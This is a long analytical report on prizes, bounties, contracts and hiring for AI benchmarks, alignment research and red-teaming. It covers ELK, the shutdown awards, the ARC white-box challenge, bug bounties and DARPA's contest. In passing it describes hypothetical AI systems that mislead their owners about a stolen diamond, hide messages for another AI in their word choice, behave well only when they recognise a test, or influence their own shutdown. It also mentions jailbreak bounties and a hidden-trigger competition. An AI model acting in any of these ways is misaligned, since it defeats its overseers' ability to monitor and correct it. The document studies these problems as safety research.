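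Ranked prizes encourage people to put more work into their best questions, but a benchmark needs every question to be sound. HLE offered half of its prize money for 50 questions, equivalent to 2% of the public test, and gave the writers of most other questions no financial reason to recheck them.

The buyer can create such a reason by holding back the payment until after an audit. Let H be the payment held back, a the chance that the audit catches a wrong answer, and r the amount by which careful checking lowers the chance that the answer is wrong. Checking is worth the writer's time if it costs less than

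a × r × H

Suppose the audit catches half of all wrong answers, and careful checking lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 20% to 5%. A $500 prize justifies $37.50 of checking, or about 22 minutes at $100 an hour. A $5,000 prize justifies nearly four hours. Without an audit, the writer gains nothing from checking.

Commissioning experts costs more per question, but lets the buyer choose the subjects and arrange a second opinion. GPQA, a 2023 test with 448 graduate-level science questions, paid writers a bonus if other experts in the field got the question right, and another if skilled people from other fields got it wrong despite having web access. The first bonus added a check on the writer's answer that HLE's filter lacked, because an expert working independently is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer as the writer.

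For example, suppose that 27% of the questions that the models fail have wrong answer keys, and that an independent expert agrees with the key on 70% of the sound questions and 10% of the faulty ones. If the buyer keeps only the questions on which the expert agrees with the key, the share with wrong keys falls from 27% to 5%. The buyer also loses 30% of the sound questions, probably including many of the hardest.

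Open participation can still be useful after experts have written the test, because it is often easier to show that an answer is wrong than to prevent the mistake. Someone who finds a wrong answer can send the buyer the published source that contradicts it. If 18% of HLE's 2,500 questions were faulty, paying $100 for the first proof of each error would cost $45,000, less than a tenth of what the organisers offered for writing the questions.

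## Prizes for alignment research

Many questions in alignment research, unlike benchmark questions, have no answer key, because nobody can say in advance what would count as a solution. Judging a proposal may also take as much expertise as producing it.

One example is eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, which means getting a model to report what it knows. An AI system might guard a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The owners want to train the system to tell them if this happens, but they can only reward answers that look right to them, so the system may learn to report whatever a person watching the camera would believe. These answers match honest ones whenever people can tell what happened. A buyer therefore can't find the best training method by testing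 the entries, because the judges don't know the right answer in the cases that matter.

Karnofsky (2022) worried in *Consider trying the ELK contest* that researchers in alignment theory get no natural feedback on whether an insight is important, and could spend years on "fake progress". Contest judges also lack this feedback, and they have much less time than the researchers.

### The AI Alignment Prize

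Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize from November 2017 to December 2018 with money from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In *From Announcement*, the three called the first round a success and raised its awards from a planned $5,000 to $15,000. The table's figures for each round come from LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Money awarded | Money per entry |
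|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The organisers stopped after the fourth round because participation kept falling and they had no good ideas for reversing this. In the discussion below *Announcement*, where Mowshowitz and Slepnev published the final results in January 2019, one reader argued that the decline should correct itself, since fewer entries give each person a better chance of winning. The average reward per entry rose fivefold, but entries still fell by three-quarters. Slepnev thought nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Prestige was a stronger incentive, but it fell along with the number of entries. Slepnev had suggested stopping, mainly because it wasn't fun to work on a project that wasn't growing.

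Several readers thought the prize mostly rewarded people who would have done the work anyway. That seems likely for *Embedded Agency*, a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant that shared first place in the last round, since $7,500 is a small incentive to write a whole series. Another winner had developed an idea in their spare time over several months, for a job application and a university statistics project. The polish of the winning entries had put off one reader, who suspected it had put off other newcomers too.

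Vanessa Kosoy's entry is the clearest case of work the prize helped bring about. Mowshowitz and Slepnev awarded it $7,500 in the third round for setting out a mathematical research agenda and explaining why its problems mattered. Kosoy wrote afterwards that without the prize the essay would probably not have existed, or would have come much later, because Kosoy was reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. ALTER, a research organisation, later offered $50,000 for the best contribution to the agenda by October 2023, with the possibility of a research job for the winner.

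### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center published a list of counterexamples so that it could judge ELK proposals without knowing what a solution looks like. The counterexamples were imagined situations in which known training methods would produce a dishonest system. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry won at least $5,000 if the judges needed a new counterexample to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea that the center hadn't considered and that either was promising enough or required a new idea to defeat.

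Contestants could email an outline and ask whether they were on the right track. If several people sent similar ideas, the center could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to address.

The contest closed in February 2022 with 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The number of awards was 28% of the number of proposals, within the range that Kireyev's simulations favoured for advertising ideas.

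The number and quality of entries surprised the organisers, and some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and the proposals were more similar than they had expected. In their list of proposals by strategy, 16 of the 29 entries under the prize-winning strategies were versions of one idea, which was to reward the system for answers that are useful to a second AI. The organisers' counterexample was a system that misleads people while hiding information for the second AI in its word choice or in made-up details.

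This is a modest research return on $274,000, but Karnofsky, who was on the center's board, wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people the center might hire. The rules also offered money for promising ideas that the center had already considered. Such ideas add no new research, but reaching one independently is good evidence of a newcomer's ability.

At least one winner later worked at the Alignment Research Center. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 and shared another $5,000 in the first round of judging, according to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, and was its vice-president of research by 2026, according to *Returning to ARC*. He might have taken the job without the prize, though.

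### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The second was shutdown, or how to build a useful system that turns off when people press a button and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave the shutdown contest a $75,000 grant.

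The AI Alignment Awards contests drew 118 entries. The organisers awarded seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000, and five honourable mentions of $1,000 each. They also published the judges' comments, which show that some winning ideas were at an early stage. John Wentworth, one of the judges, didn't find the proposal in one $11,000 entry particularly promising, but thought the entry showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. A $5,000 entry had an idea that was new to him but little technical development.

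One $6,000 prize went to a paper on using AI models to write tests for other models. Its authors had already generated 154 datasets and paid people to check the questions, so the prize probably wasn't their reason for doing the work. One of the four authors, Ethan Perez, advised the contest, and the organisers gave the money to the other three.

Some people appear in the results of more than one prize. Demski, a winner in 2018, was on the ELK list in 2022. Thane Ruthenis was on that list and then won $11,000 for work on goal misgeneralisation. Elliott Thornley won the largest award, $16,000, and planned to continue the research. These cases are weak evidence that prizes persuade anyone to stay in the field, because people already committed to it would keep entering its contests anyway.

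### The argument for much larger prizes

These three schemes paid out about $400,000 in total. By comparison, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced more than £27 million for alignment research, backing some 60 projects. Supporters of prizes can reasonably reply that nobody has tried a very large prize.

Delaney argued in *AI safety prizes* (July 2026) that prizes work well when a funder knows what it wants but not who can produce it. Applicants often know more about their own ability than they can prove to a funder, and a prize doesn't require that proof. The funder pays only for success, and the publicity can attract more work than the money alone would.

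In 2022, Rethink Priorities spent 16 hours studying a much bigger version, a possible prize of $1 billion. It guessed that the Millennium Prizes, which offered $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems, had attracted seven million hours of work over about 20 years. An alignment prize with a fortieth of that appeal would attract 175,000 hours. If the buyer eventually paid the full $1 billion, each hour would cost about $5,700. Rethink Priorities suspected that a $100 million prize would attract almost as many entries, which would lower the cost to about $570 an hour.

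Those hours would be worth buying only if they brought in people or ideas that the field couldn't get more cheaply. Kosoy's essay is some evidence that even a small prize can produce useful work, but most ELK proposals repeated what the organisers already knew. Larger prizes have not obviously done better. Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest offered between $25,000 and $50,000 for essays on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it might be. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions, only slightly more than the AI Alignment Awards received. An organiser at Open Philanthropy later said that the winning entries hadn't collectively changed the judges' views much. But this contest was for essays, and a $100 million prize might attract research groups that would ignore a $50,000 one.

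Paying only for success is hard when success is a matter of opinion. The ELK organisers could withhold their top prize because they had set a high standard for it. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, and suggests that a panel of researchers could decide instead. But contestants may then write what they think the panel wants to hear. Rethink Priorities reports a warning that outsiders won't spend years on a problem if winning depends on five alignment researchers happening to like the answer.

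Prestige may matter more than money. One commenter on the forum version of *AI safety prizes* argued that organisers overestimate the effect of a big prize fund and underestimate the value of recruiting contestants and giving them quick feedback. Another replied that money can help create prestige, though the decline of the AI Alignment Prize suggests that a few thousand dollars is not enough.

Delaney also argues for paying later. A funder can invest the money until someone succeeds, and better AI may be able to help judge the entries by then. A reader objected that contestants could invest money too. If both sides expect to double their money in a year, a £2 million prize next year is worth £1 million today to the contestant, so the funder gains nothing by waiting.

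AI judges are especially weak in this field because if researchers don't yet know how to make a model report honestly what it knows, they can't fully trust its verdict on a proposal for doing so. Human judges could still benefit from waiting to see which ideas led to something. Another reader of Delaney's essay proposed a $1 billion fund that would reward work from each of ten years, with each year's work judged by ten successive juries. That would correct some early mistakes, but a contestant might wait a decade for the last verdict.

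### How smaller prizes fail

*Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* (Wildeford, 2022) lists several reasons why prizes disappoint. The expected reward is often too small, people are sensibly cautious with their own money, and many can't afford months of unpaid work. Organisers may also think they have explained what they want when they haven't. Someone can do good work that the judges don't consider good.

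A commenter on Wildeford's notes guessed that an entry in a contest for new charitable causes took 27 hours to write. If alignment entries took as long, the ELK prize paid contestants an average of about $52 an hour, the AI Alignment Prize about $22, and the AI Alignment Awards about $21. The ELK figure is respectable, though few contestants would have earned the average.

On the same assumption, the ELK judges needed 276 hours to read 197 proposals. The center had two researchers at the time, so each would have spent about three and a half weeks on judging. The organisers admitted that their standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, that they had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", and that they had no time to correct mistakes. These problems support Wildeford's worry about how judges treat good work, and they arose even though the contest's rules were unusually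 clear for the subject.

Wildeford recommends calculating what contestants can expect to earn, giving promising teams some money in advance, and offering smaller prizes for milestones and near misses. The ELK prize's organizers did much of this. They paid 24 near misses, gave feedback on outlines, and announced some winners before the final deadline.

Delaney warns that prizes discourage people from sharing their work, so teams waste time on intermediate results that others already have. The ELK contestants did duplicate one another's ideas, but the record doesn't show how much of that duplication they would have avoided by sharing more. Some of them had learned from earlier discussion. David Dalrymple, who received a $5,000 award for work done before the contest, wrote in a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that the idea would have been about half as likely to arise without an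 earlier comment by Scott Viteri. Dalrymple asked the center to give Viteri a quarter of the award. Buyers can't count on winners to be so generous, so Delaney proposes paying contestants who share partial results or promising failed attempts.

One commenter on the AI Alignment Prize gave another explanation for its decline, which is that it ended too soon. The commenter argued that if only a few people can do outstanding alignment research, six months is too short to find and train more, and the first awards will naturally go to people already doing the work. The commenter wanted funders to promise in advance to keep a prize going. The AI Alignment Prize lasted 14 months, but its organisers announced it one round at a time, so nobody could safely plan a year's work around it. When it closed, one reader was preparing an entry for the next round, and a PhD student had hoped to enter later.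 Their cases give some support to a longer commitment, but two people are too few to show that entries would have recovered.

### Questions with checkable answers

The AI Alignment Awards show how a conceptual problem can include a part that anyone can check. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable-sounding conditions for an agent that is indifferent to shutdown are incompatible:

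- if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected score;
- if one action has a higher expected score than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it.

The second condition is meant to stop the agent from giving up points to change its chance of being shut down. An example with four actions shows the conflict.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
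|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first condition implies that the agent prefers A to B and C to D. The second implies that it prefers B to C and D to A. Its preferences therefore form a cycle, so it always prefers some other action to the one it takes.

A reader can verify this in a few minutes without trusting Snyder or the judges. It is much harder to decide whether these conditions describe what people want from an AI system they can shut down. Nate Soares, one of the judges, thought the result would help analyse other proposals, because each must give up at least one of the conditions.

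Thornley's winning entry also had both kinds of content. It proved that, under certain assumptions, more useful agents try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button in more situations. Mathematicians can check this proof. Thornley then proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down at one time and at another. Experiments would be needed to show whether this works in a powerful AI system, and Thornley called the proposed training method speculative.

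Delaney sees more promise in prizes for problems where success is easy to test. One example is a $50,000 competition run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to find a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. Delaney also suggests prizes for devices that restrict what a data centre can do and for a weak AI model that reliably catches harmful actions by a stronger one.

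The Alignment Research Center's new contest also has a score that a computer can calculate. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) introduced the contest, which is unrelated to the ARC Prize for solving puzzles. Contestants write a program that receives a neural network's weights (its internal numbers) and estimates its average output over random inputs. The obvious method is to run the network on many inputs and take the average. The center hopes for methods that work from the weights instead, because an advanced AI system might recognise a test and behave well, so that running it many times would never reveal a rare but dangerous behaviour.

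AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, scores each program by the formula

error × max(0.5, C/B)

where C is the computing power used, B is the budget, and a lower score is better. If a program only averages samples, doubling their number halves the expected squared error but doubles C. Between half the budget and the full budget, these effects cancel out, so contestants can improve only by finding a better method. The final ranking uses a hidden set of new networks.

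The first phase offered $50,000 in prizes. For the second, the organisers planned $80,000 for the three best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant observed that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". The census cites another contestant who looked at 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all without any explanation. The organisers have the code for these submissions, but the center wants ideas it can understand and develop.

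Automatic scoring also invites cheating. The center warned that contestants could tamper with the software that counts their computing power, and banned this. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) tightened the rules on code and cut each team's daily submission limit from 50 to 10.

Even a program that won legitimately would be several steps away from making AI safer. The networks in the contest have random weights and do nothing useful. The center is betting that it can first find good methods for these networks and then adapt them to trained ones. If the methods can't be adapted, the contest will have produced good methods for random networks that don't help with safety.

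### When AI can write the proof

In 2026, AI systems have proved long-standing mathematical conjectures in a form that software can check line by line. When a prize asks for a proof of a stated theorem, such checking nearly eliminates the cost of judging, so the buyer can accept entries from anyone.

The price of a proof should also fall. A $50,000 prize might once have been fair pay for months of a mathematician's work, but an AI system may now be able to do that work for much less. As with jailbreaks, the buyer should try the best available models before offering a prize. A prize for proofs would also be less useful for recruitment than the Alignment Research Center's ELK prize, because an AI-written proof may reveal little about the person who submitted it.

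The Alignment Research Center encourages contestants to use AI in its new contest. But in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), it asks them to disclose how they used AI and to label any explanation they haven't verified. The center is less interested in code that an AI has optimised until nobody can understand it.

Proof-checking software confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system or that the conclusion is what people mean by safety. For example, a proof checker would accept the claim that any agent with non-circular preferences that meets both of Snyder's conditions will never harm anyone. The claim is true only because no such agent can exist, as Snyder showed, so it is useless as a safety guarantee.

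A buyer could therefore spend most of its money on getting the statement right. It could ask experts to choose the best formal definition of a safety property, then offer a bounty to anyone who describes a system that meets the definition but is plainly unsafe. The ELK prize similarly offered money for new counterexamples. Checking one counterexample is usually much easier than deciding whether a definition covers every danger, so this part suits a bounty even though the original question does not.

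## Choosing between a contest, a contract and a hire

A buyer with a formal definition of safety can offer a bounty for counterexamples, pay a specialist a fixed fee to look for them, or employ someone to work on the problem for years. The best choice depends on how soon the buyer needs a result, whether it knows whom to ask, and how much of the work it can check afterwards.

### The price of a faster result

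Suppose each attempt at a problem costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of success. A buyer who contracts for one attempt at a time and stops at the first success pays for ten attempts on average, or $200,000. In a contest, ten people might try at once. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. They spend $200,000 between them, so the prize has to be about $307,000 for them to break even on average.

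The contest costs more per success because two or three people sometimes succeed when the buyer needs only one. The table shows how the cost rises with the number of attempts in each round.

| Attempts at once | Chance of success in a round | Average number of rounds | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | $200,000 |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 | $211,000 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | $244,000 |
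| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | $307,000 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | $455,000 |

If a round takes two months, making one attempt at a time takes 20 months on average, and a ten-person contest takes about three. A company with a release date may find the time saved worth an extra $107,000. A more patient buyer could run two attempts at a time, which nearly halves the 20-month wait and costs only 5% more than single attempts.

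A buyer who contracted ten suppliers at once would also pay an average of $307,000 per success, so the higher price pays for speed in both cases. The contest's advantages over ten contracts are that the buyer pays no prize if everyone fails and doesn't have to pick the workers.

A contest can save money because the buyer doesn't have to pick who does the work. Suppose half the available people have an 18% chance of success and the other half have a 2% chance. They know which group they are in, but the buyer doesn't. Contracts with people chosen at random still cost $200,000 per success. A prize of about $159,000 would attract five people from the stronger group, since a sixth would expect to lose money and anyone from the weaker group would expect to lose much more. The contest is faster and cheaper in this case. But a buyer who could recognise the stronger people would pay only $111,000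 per success by contracting with them one at a time.

The best people may also stay out of a contest. Davis and Davis (2004), in *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?*, note that Wilbur and Orville Wright did not compete for early aviation prizes. For five years after their first powered flight in 1903, they refused to enter contests or show their aeroplane in public, partly because they feared others would copy it. They patented it instead, and in 1909 signed a $25,000 contract with the US Army.

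### How risk and enjoyment change the prize

The $307,000 prize is enough only for risk-neutral contestants. Each of the ten stakes $20,000 on a 6.5% chance of winning, which is a large risk for someone with modest savings. In one common model of risk aversion, each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Under that model, contestants with $1 million each would need a prize of about $356,000, those with $200,000 would need $727,000, and those with $100,000 would need $2.4 million.

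A contract avoids this problem because the buyer bears the risk. A large company can spread that risk over many projects, so it needs little compensation for one failed attempt.

Enjoyment and reputation, by contrast, lower the break-even prize. If taking part is worth $10,000 to each contestant, as practice or publicity, the break-even prize for risk-neutral contestants halves to about $154,000. If it is worth more than about $7,000, the contest is cheaper than awarding one contract at a time, provided contractors wouldn't accept a lower fee for the same reasons.

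Many people value these benefits. Rethink Priorities reports that HackerOne's users have repeatedly ranked learning new skills above money as a reason for taking part. Davis and Davis conclude that gains in reputation were particularly important to winners and sponsors in the historical contests they studied.

### What the buyer knows and what it can measure

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts. According to *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002), it was the first formal treatment of how the choice among them should depend on who knows what. The choice matters when either the buyer or the researchers know more about what a project will cost or be worth. If they all know both, the buyer can choose the best projects and pay on delivery.

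A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to sell an invention for a fixed time. It uses what firms know about costs and demand, but customers pay monopoly prices. A prize avoids those prices and can motivate people just as well if the buyer knows what the result is worth. A contract lets the buyer negotiate and offer the work only to the firms that seem most efficient. Patents are little help with most of the safety work considered here, because a jailbreak or an error in a test has few lawful customers.

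Gallini and Scotchmer also explain why a fixed payment doesn't always make researchers idle. The US National Institutes of Health pays researchers in advance and doesn't withhold the money if a project fails. A researcher could take the money and do little, but would then have trouble getting the next grant. A buyer who returns to the same suppliers every year can therefore get serious work without offering a prize, whereas someone buying a single test has less influence over the supplier.

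*Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) sorts the options by how precisely the buyer can state its needs and who should bear the risk. When the buyer and supplier share the risk, the paper recommends a prize if the buyer knows its goal but not how to reach it, a contract if it knows both, and a research grant if it can name only a general area. An AI company might offer a prize for getting past a filter, sign a contract for 500 specified attacks, and give a grant for a study of why filters fail.

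Some jobs have several parts, and the buyer can measure only some of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics fear that teachers would concentrate on the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, an employer sets pay to maximise

B(t) − C(t) − ½ × r × (variance of pay)

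An employer can't directly choose how much effort a worker puts into each task, because workers put their effort where it earns them most. A bonus for one task therefore draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of one task and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus for it.

A red-teamer might spend 20 hours finding a jailbreak worth $5,000 to the company, or the same time recording failed attacks, a record worth $8,000. A bounty of $3,000 per jailbreak pays only for the jailbreak, so the red-teamer has a reason to choose the task that is less valuable to the company. An employee on a fixed salary doesn't have that reason, because they earn the same for either task.

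Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. For example, an AI company could offer outsiders a bounty for finding jailbreaks and have salaried staff keep the records.

Their model also helps explain why firms hire people instead of contracting with them. An employer can limit outside work, and this matters most when the work inside the firm is hard to measure and reward. An alignment researcher who has one contracted project and three contest entries to finish will probably spend the most time on whichever pays for visible results.

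### Browser bounties compared with a salary

The best-known cost comparison comes from *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), which covers about three years of bounties for flaws in Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers.

Chrome's programme paid 501 bounties totalling about $580,000, or roughly $1,160 each. Firefox's paid 190 totalling about $570,000, or roughly $3,000 each. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities listed as fixed in Chrome's security advisories during the period, and 24% of those in Firefox's.

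Finifter and colleagues estimate that a developer on a browser security team costs about $500 a day, based on a $100,000 salary and 50% overheads. The bounties cost $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. Based on its three-year total, each programme cost about as much as 1.3 such developers.

Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive in-house researcher found 263 flaws. An average employee would have found fewer, so the bounty looks like good value, although this comparison leaves out the cost of triage and any other useful work the in-house researchers may have done. Finifter and colleagues also expected bounties to work less well for software that attracts less attention than Chrome and Firefox.

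Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed a large private dataset and found further support for the claim that bounties are cost-effective for companies of all types. Ng worked for HackerOne, which had an interest in the result.

A count of flaws can also mislead. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) argues that such counts leave out how likely an attacker was to discover each flaw. Fixing a flaw that nobody else would have found does little for security, so fixing a hundred obscure flaws could be worth less than fixing one that attackers were about to use.

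Bounty hunters and staff may also find different flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) reports significant differences between the flaws that outside contestants, internal teams and real attackers found in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. This is a good reason to use a bounty alongside employees, but it also suggests that bounties should pay more for the kinds of flaws attackers use.

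### What bounty hunters earn

Finifter and colleagues found that most recipients of browser bounties received only one, and that the work rarely paid as much as a full-time job. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) gives similar figures for HackerOne. The six top earners in one set of data each averaged 1.17 flaws a month and $16,544 a year. Trail of Bits is a security consultancy that competes with bounties for customers, but it also mentions a contestant who earned $183,000 from Facebook in 21 months.

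According to Rethink Priorities, 22 people had each earned more than $1 million on HackerOne by 2022, but fewer than 1% of registered accounts had ever received a cash reward. Rethink Priorities estimated that companies paid about $57 million through HackerOne in 2021, when it had a million registered users, or about $57 per user. Many of those users may never have looked for a vulnerability, so the average is a poor guide to what people who work hard at it earn.

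In Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*, the security researcher Matt Tait says that full-time bounty hunters are rare in Western countries. Trail of Bits suspects that even the top earners are mostly security professionals with other jobs.

The browser companies got inexpensive work partly because their contestants didn't depend on it for a living. The same is probably true of the AI contests run by Anthropic and Gray Swan, where prize money averaged roughly $8 to $15 an hour. Contests like these suit a buyer who wants many people to try for an evening or a week. A buyer who needs the same specialist every month should expect to pay a professional fee, because someone with a full-time job elsewhere can't promise to be available.

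### Access, continuity and legal protection

A contest is easiest to run on a system that anyone can use. Some tests require more access, such as the ability to retrain the model, see its internal activity or read how the company trained it. Rethink Priorities suggests giving a few vetted contestants this access under non-disclosure agreements, or letting them study confidential details in a secure room. Each extra tester increases the risk of a leak. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 testers and more than 99% with 1,000.

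Employees also build on what they learn. Suppose it takes 80 hours to understand a company's safeguards and then 40 hours to make each finding. One employee makes ten findings in 480 hours, while ten contestants who make one each need 1,200. Some of this understanding is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't easily write it down, so the company can't simply give contestants a manual. A permanent bounty with the same participants, like OpenAI's for biology, keeps some of this knowledge as long as they keep taking part.

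Testers also need legal protection, because someone who attacks a model without permission may lose their account or face legal action. An employer or client can give permission directly when it assigns the work, but a company with an open bounty has to publish a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish testers who follow its rules. A charity that runs a bounty on another organisation's model can't grant permission, so Rethink Priorities advises such organisers to seek the developer's cooperation and check their own legal risks.

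The three arrangements also differ in what people have to report. A contestant who finds a flaw can usually keep quiet about it and give up the reward. A contract can require a supplier to promptly report every finding and any failed attacks, and an employer can ask the same of its staff. But this duty is hard to enforce when only the tester knows about the finding.

*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) shows that a contract can encourage researchers to hide good news. If an early result makes success more likely, the buyer can offer a smaller bonus for finishing the project. A researcher who expects this will keep the result secret. In the paper's model, the buyer gains nothing by adjusting the bonus to reported findings, so it can set the bonus schedule in advance.

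Outside audits usually need a contract, because auditors have to examine confidential systems and report on them even if they find no faults. In December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to form internal safety teams (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

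Each company will hire its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to be rehired may hesitate to criticise its client. A public bounty is a useful check on the auditor, since contestants earn money by finding what it missed. But a bounty can't replace the audit, because contestants don't see the company's internal records and have no duty to examine the dull parts of its system.

### Combining fixed pay with prizes

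Gallini and Scotchmer find that a buyer who doesn't know which firms are most efficient should generally combine fixed payments with prizes. They describe a model by Gandal and Scotchmer in which the buyer offers firms a menu of fixed fees and prizes. A firm's choice reveals how efficient it is, and the prize then gives the firm a reason to work at the right speed.

**A retainer with a bonus** is a simple version for one supplier. A retainer is a regular fee that keeps someone available. In the earlier example, the buyer could replace the $20,000 fee with a $15,000 retainer and a $50,000 bonus for success, which costs the same on average. Suppose the contractor could save $2,000 by cutting corners, but this would lower the chance of success from 10% to 5%. Cutting corners would be profitable under the fixed fee, but with the bonus the contractor would lose an expected $2,500 to save $2,000.

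**Funded entry** lets people with little money afford to enter a contest. If the buyer pays $15,000 of each person's costs in advance, the ten contestants with $100,000 each need a prize of about $114,000 instead of $2.4 million. Including the advances, the average cost per success is about $344,000, not much more than the $307,000 for risk-neutral contestants. Some people may take the $15,000 and do nothing, so the buyer has to choose whom to fund.

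*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) gives another reason to pay losers. In its model, researchers learn from one another's work and do too little of their own. The efficient contract guarantees something to those who don't make the discovery, but less than the discoverer receives, because people would wait for others to do the work if losers gained too much.

An invitation-only bounty, like Anthropic's private ones, limits leaks and duplicate submissions, but the buyer has to assess participants in advance, as it would for a contract.

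**A contest followed by a contract** suits an idea that someone still has to put into practice. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2017) models a buyer who can reward an innovator with money and with an advantage in winning the contract to carry out the project. In the model, the innovator should get that advantage only if the idea is valuable enough. Someone who invents a good monitoring method may not be the best person to build it, but the prospect of winning the contract is still an incentive to invent it.

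**A contest can also test candidates for a job.** SecurityWeek reported that Google and Mozilla each hired at least three people who had regularly earned bounties. Gray Swan runs a weekly contest called the Proving Ground, where people earn ten points for each break and build a public record that employers can see. This record shows whether someone can find weaknesses, but not whether they write clear reports or work well with engineers. A short paid contract would test those skills before the buyer offered a permanent job.

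### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, combined several of these methods in its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems that found and repaired flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the contest's design, with help from its organisers and all seven finalists.

A semifinal in 2024 reduced 42 entrants to seven. DARPA paid each finalist $2 million, then offered $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three places in the final. It had therefore paid 62% of the $22.5 million total before the final began, and even the team that finished last was paid for its work. Each finalist also received $85,000 worth of computing and $50,000 in credits for using AI models. This made differences in the teams' wealth matter less during the final, though richer teams could still have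 spent more on building their systems.

The final ran for about 143 hours in August 2025. A working repair earned three to six points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned one or two. Points fell with time, so a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. Teams lost only 6% of their points if half of their submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were. They could also lose up to seven points for wrongly grouping findings from different flaws, because this would waste a lot of a developer's time.

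The stages also let DARPA correct its rules. In the semifinal, a team got credit for repairing a flaw only if it had first proved the flaw existed, which hurt teams that were good at repairs but weak at finding flaws. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against every team's proofs. They also held three unscored practice rounds so that teams could fix technical problems before they lost points.

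This approach works for a large technical project that teams would struggle to fund themselves and whose results a computer can score. It also takes a lot of work from the buyer. The organisers worked with more than 100 organisations over two years, and they wrote most of the 63 planted flaws from scratch because older flaws might have been in AI models' training data. A company that wanted three weeks of jailbreak testing couldn't justify that much work.

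### Levermore's recommendations and later practice

Patrick Levermore wrote the study of AI safety bounties for Rethink Priorities in the first half of 2023, when only Twitter and OpenAI had tried bounties for finding harms from AI. He recommended testing three designs, in this order of preference.

| Design | Who takes part | Largest prize | Estimated prizes and expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body defines dangerous abilities and pays people who demonstrate them | The public | $1 million | $500,000 |
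| An AI company's expert panel rewards useful examples of failure | The public | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Vetted testers spend a week with a private system | About 20 invited people | $100,000 | $260,000 |

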